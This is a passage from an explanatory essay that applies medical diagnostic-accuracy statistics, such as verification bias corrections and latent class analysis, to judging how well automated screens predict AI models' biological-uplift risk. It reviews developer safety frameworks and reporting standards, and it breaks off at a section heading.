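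A mix of clear and borderline cases can also make two tests' errors correlated within a single group. Suppose a screen and a trial each detect 95% of clear cases of uplift and 55% of borderline ones, and 70% of the models with uplift are borderline. Each test then has a sensitivity of 67%. But the screen flags 72% of the models whose uplift the trial detects and only 57% of those the trial misses, because both tests tend to miss the borderline models. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives this as one common reason for dependence between tests, along with tests that measure the same biological marker.

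Medical researchers run into these problems regularly. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic infection in African livestock, researchers planned to treat slaughterhouse animals and live animals as two populations. Infection was about equally common in both, so they combined the two groups and relied partly on prior beliefs about one test's accuracy. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, researchers could not assume that two antibody tests were independent, because both measured the same biological process. The same objection would apply to two sets of written virology questions.

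Newer methods can allow for dependence. In simulations by Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, 2025), assuming independence worked badly for most kinds of dependence, while a flexible alternative did better. But each correlation is another unknown, so the analyst needs more tests or outside information. Egami and Shin (*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, 2026) combine three or more AI graders and use measurable features of each text, such as its difficulty, to account for shared errors. This works only if those features explain why the graders make the same mistakes.

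### Could latent class analysis work for uplift?

Too few models have been tested for these equations to give useful estimates. In the two-group example, 20 models per group would not be enough even if all the assumptions held. The 28-point difference between the groups in the share flagged would have a margin of error of about 29 points, and the 22-point difference in the trial's results would have one of about 25. The equations divide by these differences, so the estimates would be close to meaningless. Public trials cover far fewer than 40 models, and many of those are related.

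The assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. An evaluator could get two groups with different prevalence by comparing old models with new ones, but the groups would almost certainly differ in spectrum too. Two groups with a similar spectrum would probably have a similar prevalence.

A more basic problem is that latent class analysis finds whatever hidden division best explains the agreement among the tests, and that division may not be uplift. If all the tests reward written knowledge of virology, the analysis will sort models by that knowledge, even if one of the classes is labelled "uplift".

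### Error or disagreement?

A laboratory trial with too few participants is an error-prone way to test a defined effect, such as whether a model doubles the share of novices who complete certain tasks, and adding participants would reduce the error. But the results of the computer-based and laboratory trials of 2026 would probably still differ with unlimited participants, because answering questions and doing laboratory work are different activities.

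Statistical corrections can help only with errors in measuring a chosen target. Assigning the computer-based trial a sensitivity of 60% makes sense once someone has decided what it should detect. If that is uplift in laboratory work, researchers could in principle measure how often the trial is wrong. But data on agreement cannot settle whether a policy should address laboratory work or access to expert knowledge.

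In a small example from Crayton's experiment, one prompt asked a model to reconsider its answer about something invented, such as a film, while another allowed it to answer as if the film existed. A model that gave a detailed answer to the second prompt might just have been following instructions. Even with perfect grading, the two sets of answers would not be comparable, because they measure different behaviours.

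### What evaluators can still report

An evaluator with two defensible references should publish a separate accuracy table for each, because pooled results would describe neither target condition. According to Obradović, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration asks researchers to label results "apparent" when they use a reference other than the accepted standard. Uplift has no accepted standard, so "agreement with the laboratory trial" would be a more accurate heading than "sensitivity".

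A sensitivity analysis then shows how much the results depend on the reference's assumed error rates. If the errors are independent, an evaluator who saw only the bottom row of the first table could correct the screen's sensitivity as follows:

Se = (Sp′ × share flagged − share flagged but cleared by the trial) ÷ (share in which the trial found uplift + Sp′ − 1)

| Assumed specificity of the trial | Corrected sensitivity of the screen |
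|---|---|
| 100% | 76% |
| 98% | 81% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 93% | 99% |
| 90% | 120% (impossible) |

Small changes in the trial's assumed specificity greatly change the screen's corrected sensitivity, because the trial labels few models positive and false positives make up a large share of them. The last row also shows that, if the errors are independent and sampling error is ignored, the trial's specificity can't be 90%. The trial's assumed sensitivity affects only the screen's corrected specificity, which rises from 71% to 86% as the assumed sensitivity falls from 100% to 50%.

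An evaluator can bound the screen's accuracy without assuming that its errors are independent of the trial's. Suppose the evaluator knows that the trial has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The trial found uplift in 75 models, 15 of them wrongly, and missed 40 of the 100 models that have uplift. The screen flagged 57 of the 75. At worst, those 57 include all 15 mistakes and the screen flagged none of the 40 missed models, so it caught 42 of the 100 models with uplift. At best, all 57 have uplift and the screen also flagged all 40, so it caught 97. The screen's sensitivity is therefore between 42% and 97%, and its specificity between 64% and 82%.

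Obradović narrows such ranges by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference is wrong about a case, the test is at least as likely to be wrong as right. This is plausible for rapid COVID-19 tests, because a swab that picks up no virus will make both the rapid test and the laboratory reference test come back negative. In one manufacturer's study, the rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. If the laboratory test detected 90% of infections and never gave a false positive, the true figure was between 20% and 23.9%.

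The same assumption would limit the invented screen's sensitivity to between 42% and 70%, and its specificity to between 64% and 73%. For a model with a 5% prior and no flag, the estimated risk would be between 2.1% and 4.6%. Both are above the 2% threshold from the earlier example, so the developer should run a trial. If the errors were independent, the estimated risk from the same table of results would be 0.7%, and the developer could skip the trial.

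## What if only high-scoring models are put through a trial?

The calculations with 400 invented models assumed that every model went through a trial. At $1.9 million a trial, nobody will run one on every model, and the models chosen will probably be those that scored well on the screen. This causes verification bias, the error that arises when the screening result influences which models get the reference standard, or which reference standard they get.

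Screening for prostate cancer has the same problem. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml (Cronin and Vickers, 2008, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). Few men below the cut-off have a biopsy, so there is little information on how many of them have cancer. This is partial verification, in which only some cases get the reference standard.

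In differential verification, different cases get different reference standards. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of a lung scan for blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 57 had an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels that was the accepted way to confirm the diagnosis. Researchers followed the other 74 for a year to see whether signs of a clot appeared. Among the 57, the scan was right 91% of the time, so about five people had a clot. Counting the other 74 as free of clots raised the figure to 96%. The researchers thought the true figure was between the two, probably nearer 96%, but a year without symptoms is weaker evidence than an angiogram.

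If mostly high-scoring models get the reference standard, many of the cases the screen missed are never found, so sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low. If high scorers get a good reference standard and low scorers get a poor one, sensitivity and specificity both look too high.

### How models get chosen for closer study

Active Site picked the models for its laboratory trial by their scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and a set of DNA cloning problems, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. That was sensible for testing whether the best available models help novices, but the trial provides no evidence about models that score badly.

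The wider public record has a similar gap. Every model with a VCT score in Anterola and colleagues' table of uplift evidence scored about 30% or higher, while the average virologist scored 22%. A screen with its cut-off at that average would have flagged all of those models, so trials on them could never reveal a model that the screen had missed.

Company policies make this pattern routine. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every model that the policy covers first takes automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" fixed in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and has three options:

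- If the scores are below the thresholds, it may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend "no further action".
- If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.
- It can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and needs safeguards.

Low scorers are therefore the least likely to get close study, but very high scorers may not get it either, because the committee can go straight to safeguards. Deep dives will tend to go to models whose results leave the committee unsure, so the spectrum of models with good evidence will be narrow as well as skewed.

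OpenAI describes periodic deep dives as a way to validate its automated tests. The committee could order one for a low-scoring model, but the testing rules don't require it. The company also aims for tests with "high precision and high recall". Recall is another name for sensitivity, and measuring it requires studying some models that scored low.

The policy may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. But the company was still using the existing policy in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the policy's highest cybersecurity threshold.

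OpenAI explains in a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has. OpenAI therefore relies most on low scores, which it is least likely to check.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts with an extra stage, in which Google decides whether an updated model needs a new assessment by looking at features such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. The assessment uses "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, which Google sets low enough to give notice before a model reaches a critical capability level. A model that reaches the threshold gets closer analysis, with outside experts if needed. If the assessment indicates that a model is below the capability levels, Google deems its risk acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*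 (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's approach. Developers match each dangerous capability to a test score, and a score below that level supports the argument that the model needs no mitigations.

If closer analysis shows that a flagged model is still far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold, so a false alarm can lead to a better threshold. A miss is much less likely to do so, because a model below the threshold doesn't trigger the analysis that would reveal the mistake. Google does learn something about such models by monitoring them after release, but verification is then differential, because flagged models get expert analysis while the others get something more like the lung patients' year of follow-up.

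Anthropic's published trials have also mostly tested its strongest models. One partial exception is the planning trial that included Claude Sonnet 4 as well as the more capable Claude Opus 4.

### Correcting for the missing trials

Suppose a screen flags 20 of 100 models. All 20 go through a trial, and 12 give uplift. Eight of the 80 unflagged models go through the same trial, and one of those eight gives uplift.

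| | Uplift | No uplift | No trial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 7 | 72 | 80 |

Among the 28 models with trial results, sensitivity is 12 ÷ 13 = 92% and specificity is 7 ÷ 15 = 47%. Both figures are misleading because flagged models make up 71% of these 28 but only 20% of all models.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the models without trials resemble those with trials that had the same screening result. One in eight of the unflagged models with trials gave uplift, so the correction estimates that 10 of all 80 would, and that 70 would not:

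corrected sensitivity = 12 ÷ (12 + 10) = 55%

corrected specificity = 70 ÷ (70 + 8) = 90%

The screen misses almost half of the dangerous models and raises few false alarms, though before correction it seemed to catch nearly every dangerous model and raise many false alarms. Corrections this large also occur in real studies. Pavlou and colleagues report that correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of a heart scan from 98% to 65% and raised its estimated specificity from 13% to 67%.

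In the invented example, the error would change a developer's decision. For a new model with a 5% prior that the screen does not flag, the uncorrected figures give an estimated risk of 0.9%. This is below the 2% threshold used earlier, so the developer would release the model without a trial. The corrected figures give 2.6%, so the developer would run a trial first.

The predictive values don't need the correction. In the table, 60% of flagged models give uplift, as do an estimated 12.5% of unflagged ones. Under the same assumption about the models without trials, these figures hold for the whole group of 100. A developer screening models from a group just like this one could use them as they are, but would need the corrected sensitivity and specificity to use the screen where uplift is rarer or more common.

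The diagnostic odds ratio, used earlier to compare studies with different designs, also stays at 10.5 after the correction, because sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. Pavlou and colleagues suggest this may be why Lijmer's review of medical studies found no effect of partial verification on that measure (a ratio of 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.3). The same review found that differential verification inflated it by a factor of 2.2.

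A version of the example with differential verification shows how that happens. Suppose 10 of the 80 unflagged models give uplift. Instead of putting the 80 through a trial, the developer gives them a cheaper check that detects three of the 10 and produces no false positives. The screen's sensitivity then appears to be 12 ÷ 15 = 80% and its specificity 77 ÷ 85 = 91%, when the true figures are 55% and 90%. If the developer skips the check and treats "no further action" as proof of no uplift, the sensitivity will appear to be 100% for any screen that flags at least one model with uplift.

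### What the correction assumes

The Begg–Greenes correction requires that, among models with the same screening result, a model's chance of getting a trial doesn't depend on whether it truly gives uplift. Developers could easily violate this condition. Suppose staff were worried about 10 of the 80 unflagged models and chose all eight models for trial from those 10, and one of the eight gave uplift. The correction would apply that one-in-eight rate to all 80 and estimate the screen's sensitivity at 55%. But if none of the other 70 would give uplift, the screen missed only about one model and its true sensitivity is about 91%.

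The error can also go the other way. Suppose half of the unflagged models are small and half are large, and the developer puts only eight small ones through a trial because they are cheap to run. If one in eight small models and one in four large ones give uplift, the screen missed 15 models and its sensitivity is 44%.

A correction for verification bias may have to rely on very little data. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed a prostate study in which 403 men each had a PSA test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound scan. The researchers advised any man with at least one positive result to have a biopsy. Only one of the 221 men with three negative results had a biopsy, after a computer program spotted something suspicious on his MRI scan. The basic correction would assign his biopsy result to the other 220, although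 the finding that led to his biopsy made him a poor representative of them.

If researchers have recorded why some cases got the reference standard, they can group cases by those reasons and apply the correction within each group. Day and colleagues extended the method to all eight combinations of three test results. A developer could separate small models from large ones, or models that worried the staff from the rest. But each division leaves fewer trials per group, and dividing the models doesn't help if nobody recorded why they were chosen for a trial.

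### One trial result can change the answer

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the results for the few unflagged models that went through a trial. The next table shows how the estimate would change with the results of the eight trials.

| Unflagged models with uplift (of 8 tried) | Estimated number among all 80 | Corrected sensitivity | Corrected specificity |
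|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 91% |
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 38% | 88% |
| 3 | 30 | 29% | 86% |

If 10 of the 80 give uplift, a random sample of eight has about a one-in-three chance of including none of them. In that case, the developer would report a sensitivity of 100% for a screen that misses nearly half of the dangerous models.

The screen could have a much lower sensitivity even though none of the eight trials found uplift. If 31% of unflagged models gave uplift, eight chosen at random would still have a 5% chance of including none. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore about 25 of the 80 unflagged models, which would make the sensitivity 12 ÷ (12 + 25) = 32%. Specificity would change much less because it depends mainly on the large number of models without uplift.

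Cronin and Vickers found a published case of this kind, a study of a self-collected swab for cervical cancer. It included 435 women, but only 122 had the reference examination. The corrected sensitivity was 100%, and the researchers gave no confidence interval. If just one woman with a negative swab had turned out to have the disease, the sensitivity would have been 70%. The heart scan study's estimate was much more stable because the study included 32 missed cases. Its sensitivity was 65%, and it would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

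To see how large the problem is, Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured the test's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and they set the true AUC at 0.75. They then hid the disease status of most patients, keeping it more often for those with high scores, and applied the correction.

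Repeating the hiding step five times in one simulated group changed only which patients were chosen, but the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852. Among patients with below-average scores who got the reference standard, the number of missed cases ranged from zero to four.

They then ran the whole simulation 2,000 times for each of several patterns of verification.

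| Patients who got the reference standard | Average corrected AUC | Middle 95% of results | 95% intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.750 | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| 60%, more often high scorers | 0.750 | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| 30%, more often high scorers | 0.752 | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| 10%, more often high scorers | 0.758 | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 0.751 | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
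| 60%, almost no low scorers | 0.728 | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The correction was nearly right on average, but it could be badly wrong in a single study. When only 10% of patients were verified, mostly high scorers, a study of 5,000 patients was about as precise as a fully verified study of 100.

The last two rows matter most for planning uplift trials. Testing about 500 patients across the range of scores with the reference standard worked better than testing about 3,000, almost none of whom had low scores. Similarly, a developer who keeps adding trials of high-scoring models will learn little about how many dangerous models the screen misses.

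The intervals in the simulation were also falsely reassuring. Cronin and Vickers calculated them by bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the patients in the study to see how much the estimate varies. If the study found no missed cases, none of the new samples can contain one, so every sample gives a sensitivity of 100%. An evaluator who found no uplift in eight unflagged models would have the same problem, and should report the 32% lower bound instead of a bootstrapped interval.

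### Trials for low-scoring models

Day and colleagues repeat a recommendation to give the reference standard to a random sample of people with negative results. Cronin and Vickers suggest the same remedy for researchers who expect verification bias when planning a study. For AI models, this would mean putting a random sample of low scorers through the same trial as the flagged models. Random selection can't depend on which models truly give uplift, so the correction's main assumption holds.

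Random selection removes the bias but not the imprecision. If 16 of the 80 unflagged models had trials and none gave uplift, the screen's sensitivity could still be as low as about 50%. Showing that it was at least 80% would take 42 trials, all negative, at a cost of about $80 million. (These figures allow for the group containing only 80 models, which matters once trials cover a large share of it.)

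A developer who can run only a few trials might reasonably object to using them on models that are probably harmless. Cronin and Vickers take a similar objection seriously in medicine, where a random biopsy can injure a healthy person. A needless trial of a model mainly wastes scarce money and time.

A few trials of unflagged models can expose a bad screen, though the objection is right that they can't prove a screen safe. If 10 of the 80 unflagged models give uplift, eight random trials will find at least one 67% of the time, and 16 will do so 91% of the time. Finding one would show the developer that a low score isn't enough to justify a release. To be 95% confident that the rate of uplift among unflagged models was below 2%, the threshold for running a trial, the developer would need about 150 random trials that all found no uplift. Until a developer has other good evidence that the rate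 is low, a trial of an unflagged model isn't clearly a waste.

The developer could also move some trials from flagged models to unflagged ones. In the invented example, 28 trials covered all 20 flagged models and eight unflagged ones. Covering 10 flagged and 18 unflagged models instead would reduce the standard error of the corrected sensitivity from about 22 percentage points to about 14. But 10 flagged models would then have no trial. Their developers could give them stronger safeguards anyway, as OpenAI's policy allows, though some of those safeguards would be unnecessary.

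Another way to save money is to sample more heavily from the low scorers just below the cut-off, where misses are most likely. Suppose 30 of the unflagged models scored just below it and 50 scored far below. The developer randomly picks six of the 30 and two of the 50, and finds uplift in two of the six and neither of the two. The estimate is 30 × 2/6 + 50 × 0/2 = 10 missed models, for a sensitivity of 55%. Treating the eight trials as one random sample would wrongly give 20 missed models and a sensitivity of 38%.

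Two trials tell the developer very little about the 50 lowest-scoring models, so this plan relies on the assumption that those models rarely give uplift. That assumption is reasonable for an old, weak model but much less safe for one that scored low because it refused questions or lacked suitable tools. The developer should put models that scored low for those reasons in a separate group with a higher chance of a trial.

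Adding a low-scoring model to a trial that is already going ahead is probably the best value, since most of a trial's costs are fixed. The group using that model could share the existing comparison group but would still need enough participants of its own. Using a model that is already public would mean that no release had to wait for the result.

A planning exercise or computer-based trial would be cheaper still, but using it only for low scorers would cause differential verification. To avoid this, a developer could give the cheap trial to a sample of models across the full range of scores, then give the laboratory trial to a random subset of both flagged and unflagged models. The developer could then use the subset to estimate how often the two trials agree, and whether they agree less often for low scorers.

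Monitoring models after release costs the least per model but provides almost no information about rare disasters. The median forecasts given earlier were a 0.7% chance of a major outbreak in a year with fivefold uplift, compared with 0.3% originally. On those figures, a year without an outbreak would have a likelihood ratio of 0.993 ÷ 0.997, or about 0.996, and leave a 5% prior at about 5%. Records of attempted misuse could be more informative, but only if the developer can see what people do with the model, which it usually can't once they have downloaded it.

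An evaluator who can't run any more trials can still report the range of possible sensitivities. The screen's sensitivity is 12 ÷ 13 = 92% if none of the 72 models without trials gives uplift, and 12 ÷ 85 = 14% if all of them do. The uncorrected figure of 92% is therefore the highest sensitivity compatible with the trial results.

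## How should a study of screening accuracy be designed?

A developer can avoid many of these problems by planning the accuracy study before running any trials. No one appears to have published such a study for an uplift screen. The design below adapts medical practice to AI models, and the numbers in its examples are invented.

### Define uplift, then fix the screen

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to start from the decision that a test will inform, and to agree on the threshold when designing the test. Disputes about what counts as dangerous do far more damage after the results are known. For an accuracy study, the threshold must name a user, a task, a baseline and a size of uplift. For example, in the chemical scenario of Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a user with some relevant college coursework but no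 degree had to plan an attack with at least 100 casualties on a budget of $7,500. The baseline was a search engine, and the required improvement was 10% of the scoring scale.

The task should also be a real obstacle for an attacker. In its plan for a working group on biological evaluations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) requires evidence that the measured capability would ease a bottleneck on a path to harm or make the harm worse.

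Next, the evaluator records everything that affects a score, including the items, prompts, tools, answer format and treatment of refusals. Answer format alone can change which models a screen flags, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows with the VCT. OpenAI used an early version in which models picked one correct answer, and o1 and o3 both scored 59%. In SecureBio's recommended format, which requires models to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A cut-off of 40% would flag both models in the first format but only o3 in the second.

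The evaluator must also set the cut-off before seeing any trial results. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, advise on testing AI systems that read medical scans. They say the choice of cut-off should depend on the test's role, with sensitivity mattering more when the test decides who gets a closer look. They also warn that accuracy looks too high if developers try many versions of a system on the same test set and keep the best. When a trial includes few models, choosing the best of many screens in this way can make a worthless screen look good. If an evaluator has trial results for eight models and tries 20 unrelated screens that flag models by coin toss, there is about an even chance that at least one screen will classify seven or more of the eight correctly.

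### Enrol every model released in a period

Chalkidou and colleagues recommend enrolling patients consecutively or at random. For AI models, an evaluator could enrol every model released in one year by developers with a published safety policy, including small and cheap models. Writing this rule in advance prevents the evaluator from hand-picking clear cases, which happens in two-gate studies.

When a disease is rare, Chalkidou and colleagues accept a hybrid design that includes everyone with the disease and a random sample of those without it. Evaluators can't copy this directly, because they need a trial to learn which models give uplift. They can instead select by screening result, running trials on all flagged models and a random sample of the rest, and then apply the Begg–Greenes correction.

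Some model families should be used only for testing, with none of their models used in development. In medicine, a test set can come from the same hospitals at a later date or from different hospitals, and Chalkidou and colleagues consider different hospitals the better check. Testing on a held-out family is like testing at a different hospital, so it should be a better check than testing on a new model from a familiar family. The held-out families should include strong models, because in the experiments with shortened benchmarks, a jump in ability caused larger errors than a change of family.

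The evaluator also shouldn't drop models that produce no usable score, for example because they refuse most of the items. Chalkidou and colleagues want studies to report how many scans an AI system couldn't read, and a study of screening accuracy can similarly report how many models produced no usable score.

### Run the trials

Suppose 30 models from eight families come out during the year, and the screen flags 12. The evaluator runs trials on those 12 and on six of the rest, chosen at random. The 18 models tested can share one comparison group of people who have only the internet. A common rule sets the size of that group at the size of each model's group times the square root of the number of models tested, which is about 4.2 here. With 30 people per model, the comparison group would have 127 people and the whole study would have 667, compared with 527 in Amazon's study.

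If 30% of the comparison group can complete the task, each trial would have about an 86% chance of distinguishing a doubled success rate from no effect. This is feasible for tasks done on a computer. Success was much rarer in Active Site's laboratory trial, so a laboratory study would have to be far larger, and the evaluator might run laboratory trials on only a random subset of the 18 models. Because the models share a comparison group, all 18 will look more helpful than they are if the group's members happen to be unusually weak.

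Whoever grades the participants' work shouldn't know whether a participant had access to a model, which model it was, or how it scored on the screen. Participants will notice they are using AI, but they needn't know which model they have.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines. It recommends fixing the exact model version and warns about members of the comparison group who secretly use AI. If a model raises the success rate from 30% to 60%, but a fifth of the comparison group secretly uses an equally good model, that group's success rate rises to 36%. The measured uplift ratio then falls from 2 to about 1.7.

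The guidelines also set the significance level for new causal claims at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%. Vaccaro and colleagues want 5%, with 95% power, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% power at 0.5% with the same number of participants.

For an accuracy study, neither level is clearly better. In the earlier group of 400 models, the invented screen had a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 80%. The table shows how accurate the screen would appear when judged against each kind of trial, if the errors were independent.

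| Trial's significance level | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (80% power) | 84% | 76% |
| 0.5% (50% power) | 89% | 70% |

The stricter trial produces few false positives, so it gives a better estimate of the screening test's sensitivity. But it also misses more real uplift, which makes the test's specificity look worse. The evaluator should publish each model's estimated uplift and its interval so that readers can apply either rule.

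Repeating a few trials would show how stable the labels are. A table by Vaccaro and colleagues lists two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from trials in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic's report on the model gave an uplift ratio of 2.1, and its next report gave 1.5. With a twofold threshold, the model would have had the target condition in one trial but not the other.

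### How little a few models can prove

If a screen catches all n models with uplift, the lower end of the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 0.025^(1/n). For n = 5, that is 48%, because a screen with a sensitivity of 48% would catch all five about 2.5% of the time.

| Models with uplift | Lower bound if the screen catches all | Lower bound if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 28% |
| 10 | 69% | 56% |
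| 20 | 83% | 75% |

To get a lower bound of 95% on sensitivity, the evaluator would have to test 72 models that give uplift and miss none of them. If only a quarter of models gave uplift, the evaluator would have to enrol about 80 models to find 20 that do, and nearly 290 to find 72.

Random sampling adds more uncertainty. Suppose the 30-model study finds uplift in eight of the 12 flagged models and in none of the six unflagged ones. That result would not be very surprising even if as many as five of the other 12 unflagged models gave uplift, so the sensitivity among these 30 models alone could be as low as 8 ÷ 13, or 62%.

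These calculations also treat the models as unrelated. If a developer trains a whole family to refuse virology questions, for instance, the screen may miss every model in it for the same reason. Survey statisticians handle this by calculating an effective sample size:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of models per family, and ρ is the correlation between the screen's results for two models in the same family. The table applies the formula to an example in which the screen catches all 20 models with uplift, five from each of four families.

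| Correlation within families (ρ) | Effective number of models | Lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 58% |
| 1 | 4 | 40% |

If the screen catches every model, the results can't show which row is right, because there are no misses that could cluster in one family. The evaluator should therefore report the number of families and models, and give each family's results separately.

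A study should also report results separately for models near the threshold and models far from it. STARD, the main reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic tests, similarly recommends that researchers describe how severe the disease was among participants, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues.

### Clinical checklists and STREAM

Medicine has separate checklists for reporting an accuracy study and for judging its risk of bias. STARD is a reporting checklist. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items after consultation with more than 240 people. These items cover the data, the AI system and how researchers evaluated it, and whether it treats groups of patients fairly. In those studies the AI system is the test, but in uplift screening it is being tested,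 as a patient would be. An evaluator would therefore have to adapt the data items to describe the development models and the fairness items to compare model families.

The current tool for assessing bias is QUADAS-3, which came out in February 2026. Reviewers first describe an ideal accuracy trial for their question, then compare real studies with it. The University of Bristol lists four domains in which reviewers judge the risk of bias. The right-hand column below applies these domains to uplift.

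| QUADAS-3 domain | A likely problem in a study of uplift screening |
|---|---|
| Participants | The evaluator picked old, weak models and new, strong ones |
| Index test | The evaluator chose the cut-off after seeing the trial results |
| Target condition | The policy concerns laboratory work, but the trial tested written plans |
| Analysis | The evaluator left out models that had no trial |

According to *Quadas-3* (2026), reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate instead of the study as a whole. This suits uplift screening because, when models that score low on the screen rarely get a trial, the uncorrected sensitivity can be badly wrong even if the estimated share of flagged models that give uplift is sound.

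The nearest equivalent for AI developers is STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it with feedback from 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- the threat that a test is relevant to
- how its makers built and graded it
- how evaluators drew out the model's abilities
- the model's performance
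- the human or other baseline
- the interpretation of the results

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. For example, it gets partial credit for stating whether a score is strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, the report must give the exact score ranges, explain the reason for them, and say whether the developer set them before the test. Developers can withhold sensitive details if an independent body checks them and vouches for them in the report.

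Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of its criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 can apply to one test. At least one report fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23, but no single test came close. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for a set of long written questions. The best results in the other two reports were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

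None of the reports included an example item, a full account of how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The Gemini report also omitted human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. All three reports predate STREAM, so they are a poor guide to current practice.

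STREAM has no criterion for a screen's sensitivity or specificity, or for comparing its results with a reference standard. A developer could get full credit for saying that scores below 60% rule out a capability, even if nobody had compared that cut-off with a trial. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, and that a report can comply even when its tests are badly flawed. A report on one model couldn't establish a screen's accuracy, but STREAM could require developers to cite a separate accuracy study for each cut-off they rely on, or to state that none exists.

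Guidance on benchmarks and trials has mostly developed separately, although an accuracy study needs both. STREAM excludes human-uplift trials, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only automated tests. The 33 guidelines for randomised trials cover only the trials. NTI's working group may help connect the two. It plans to specify what further study is needed where published results don't support a direct comparison.

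### Does the clinical approach suit AI models?

The most serious objection is the shortage of independent models. A developer can't recruit another hundred model families, and the tables above show that a perfect record on a few models proves little. But a small study is still useful, because it is much better at rejecting bad screens than at certifying good ones. If a screen misses two of five unrelated models with uplift, the upper end of the 95% interval for its sensitivity is just under 95%, and the developer can stop treating low scores as near-proof of safety.

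A yes-or-no label discards information because uplift is a matter of degree, but developers have to make yes-or-no decisions about releases and safeguards. An evaluator can also publish the underlying ratios and calculate accuracy at several thresholds. Imprecise estimates from small trials are a harder problem. In the 30-model study, a measured ratio of 2 would have an interval from about 1.3 to 3.0. The evaluator would have to label many models near the threshold "undecided", and dropping them from the analysis would make the screen look more accurate than it is.

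The baseline also shifts as AI spreads. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20% can with today's public AI models, and 36% can with a new model. The new model's uplift ratio is 3.6 against the old baseline and 1.8 against the current one. If the threshold is a twofold uplift, a screen that flags the new model is correct against the old baseline but gives a false positive against the current one. An evaluator can fix the baseline by date, add a second comparison group with current tools, and report the screen's accuracy against each.

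Updating the baseline with every release can hide a cumulative change. If each new model gives 1.5 times the success rate of the one before, no release reaches a twofold threshold, but after three releases the rate is 3.4 times the original. A fixed baseline would reveal this, while an updated baseline is more useful for estimating what a new release would add.

Finally, an accuracy study can't determine how much uplift society should accept, but once a policy sets an explicit threshold, a screen's accuracy at that threshold is a factual question. Critics can object that such a target condition isn't a fact about the model in the way a tumour is a fact about a patient, but medicine also sets some thresholds by convention, as with diabetes. If the threshold is vague, a company could choose its meaning after seeing the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026)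 reports that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

### Predicting uplift, or testing every release

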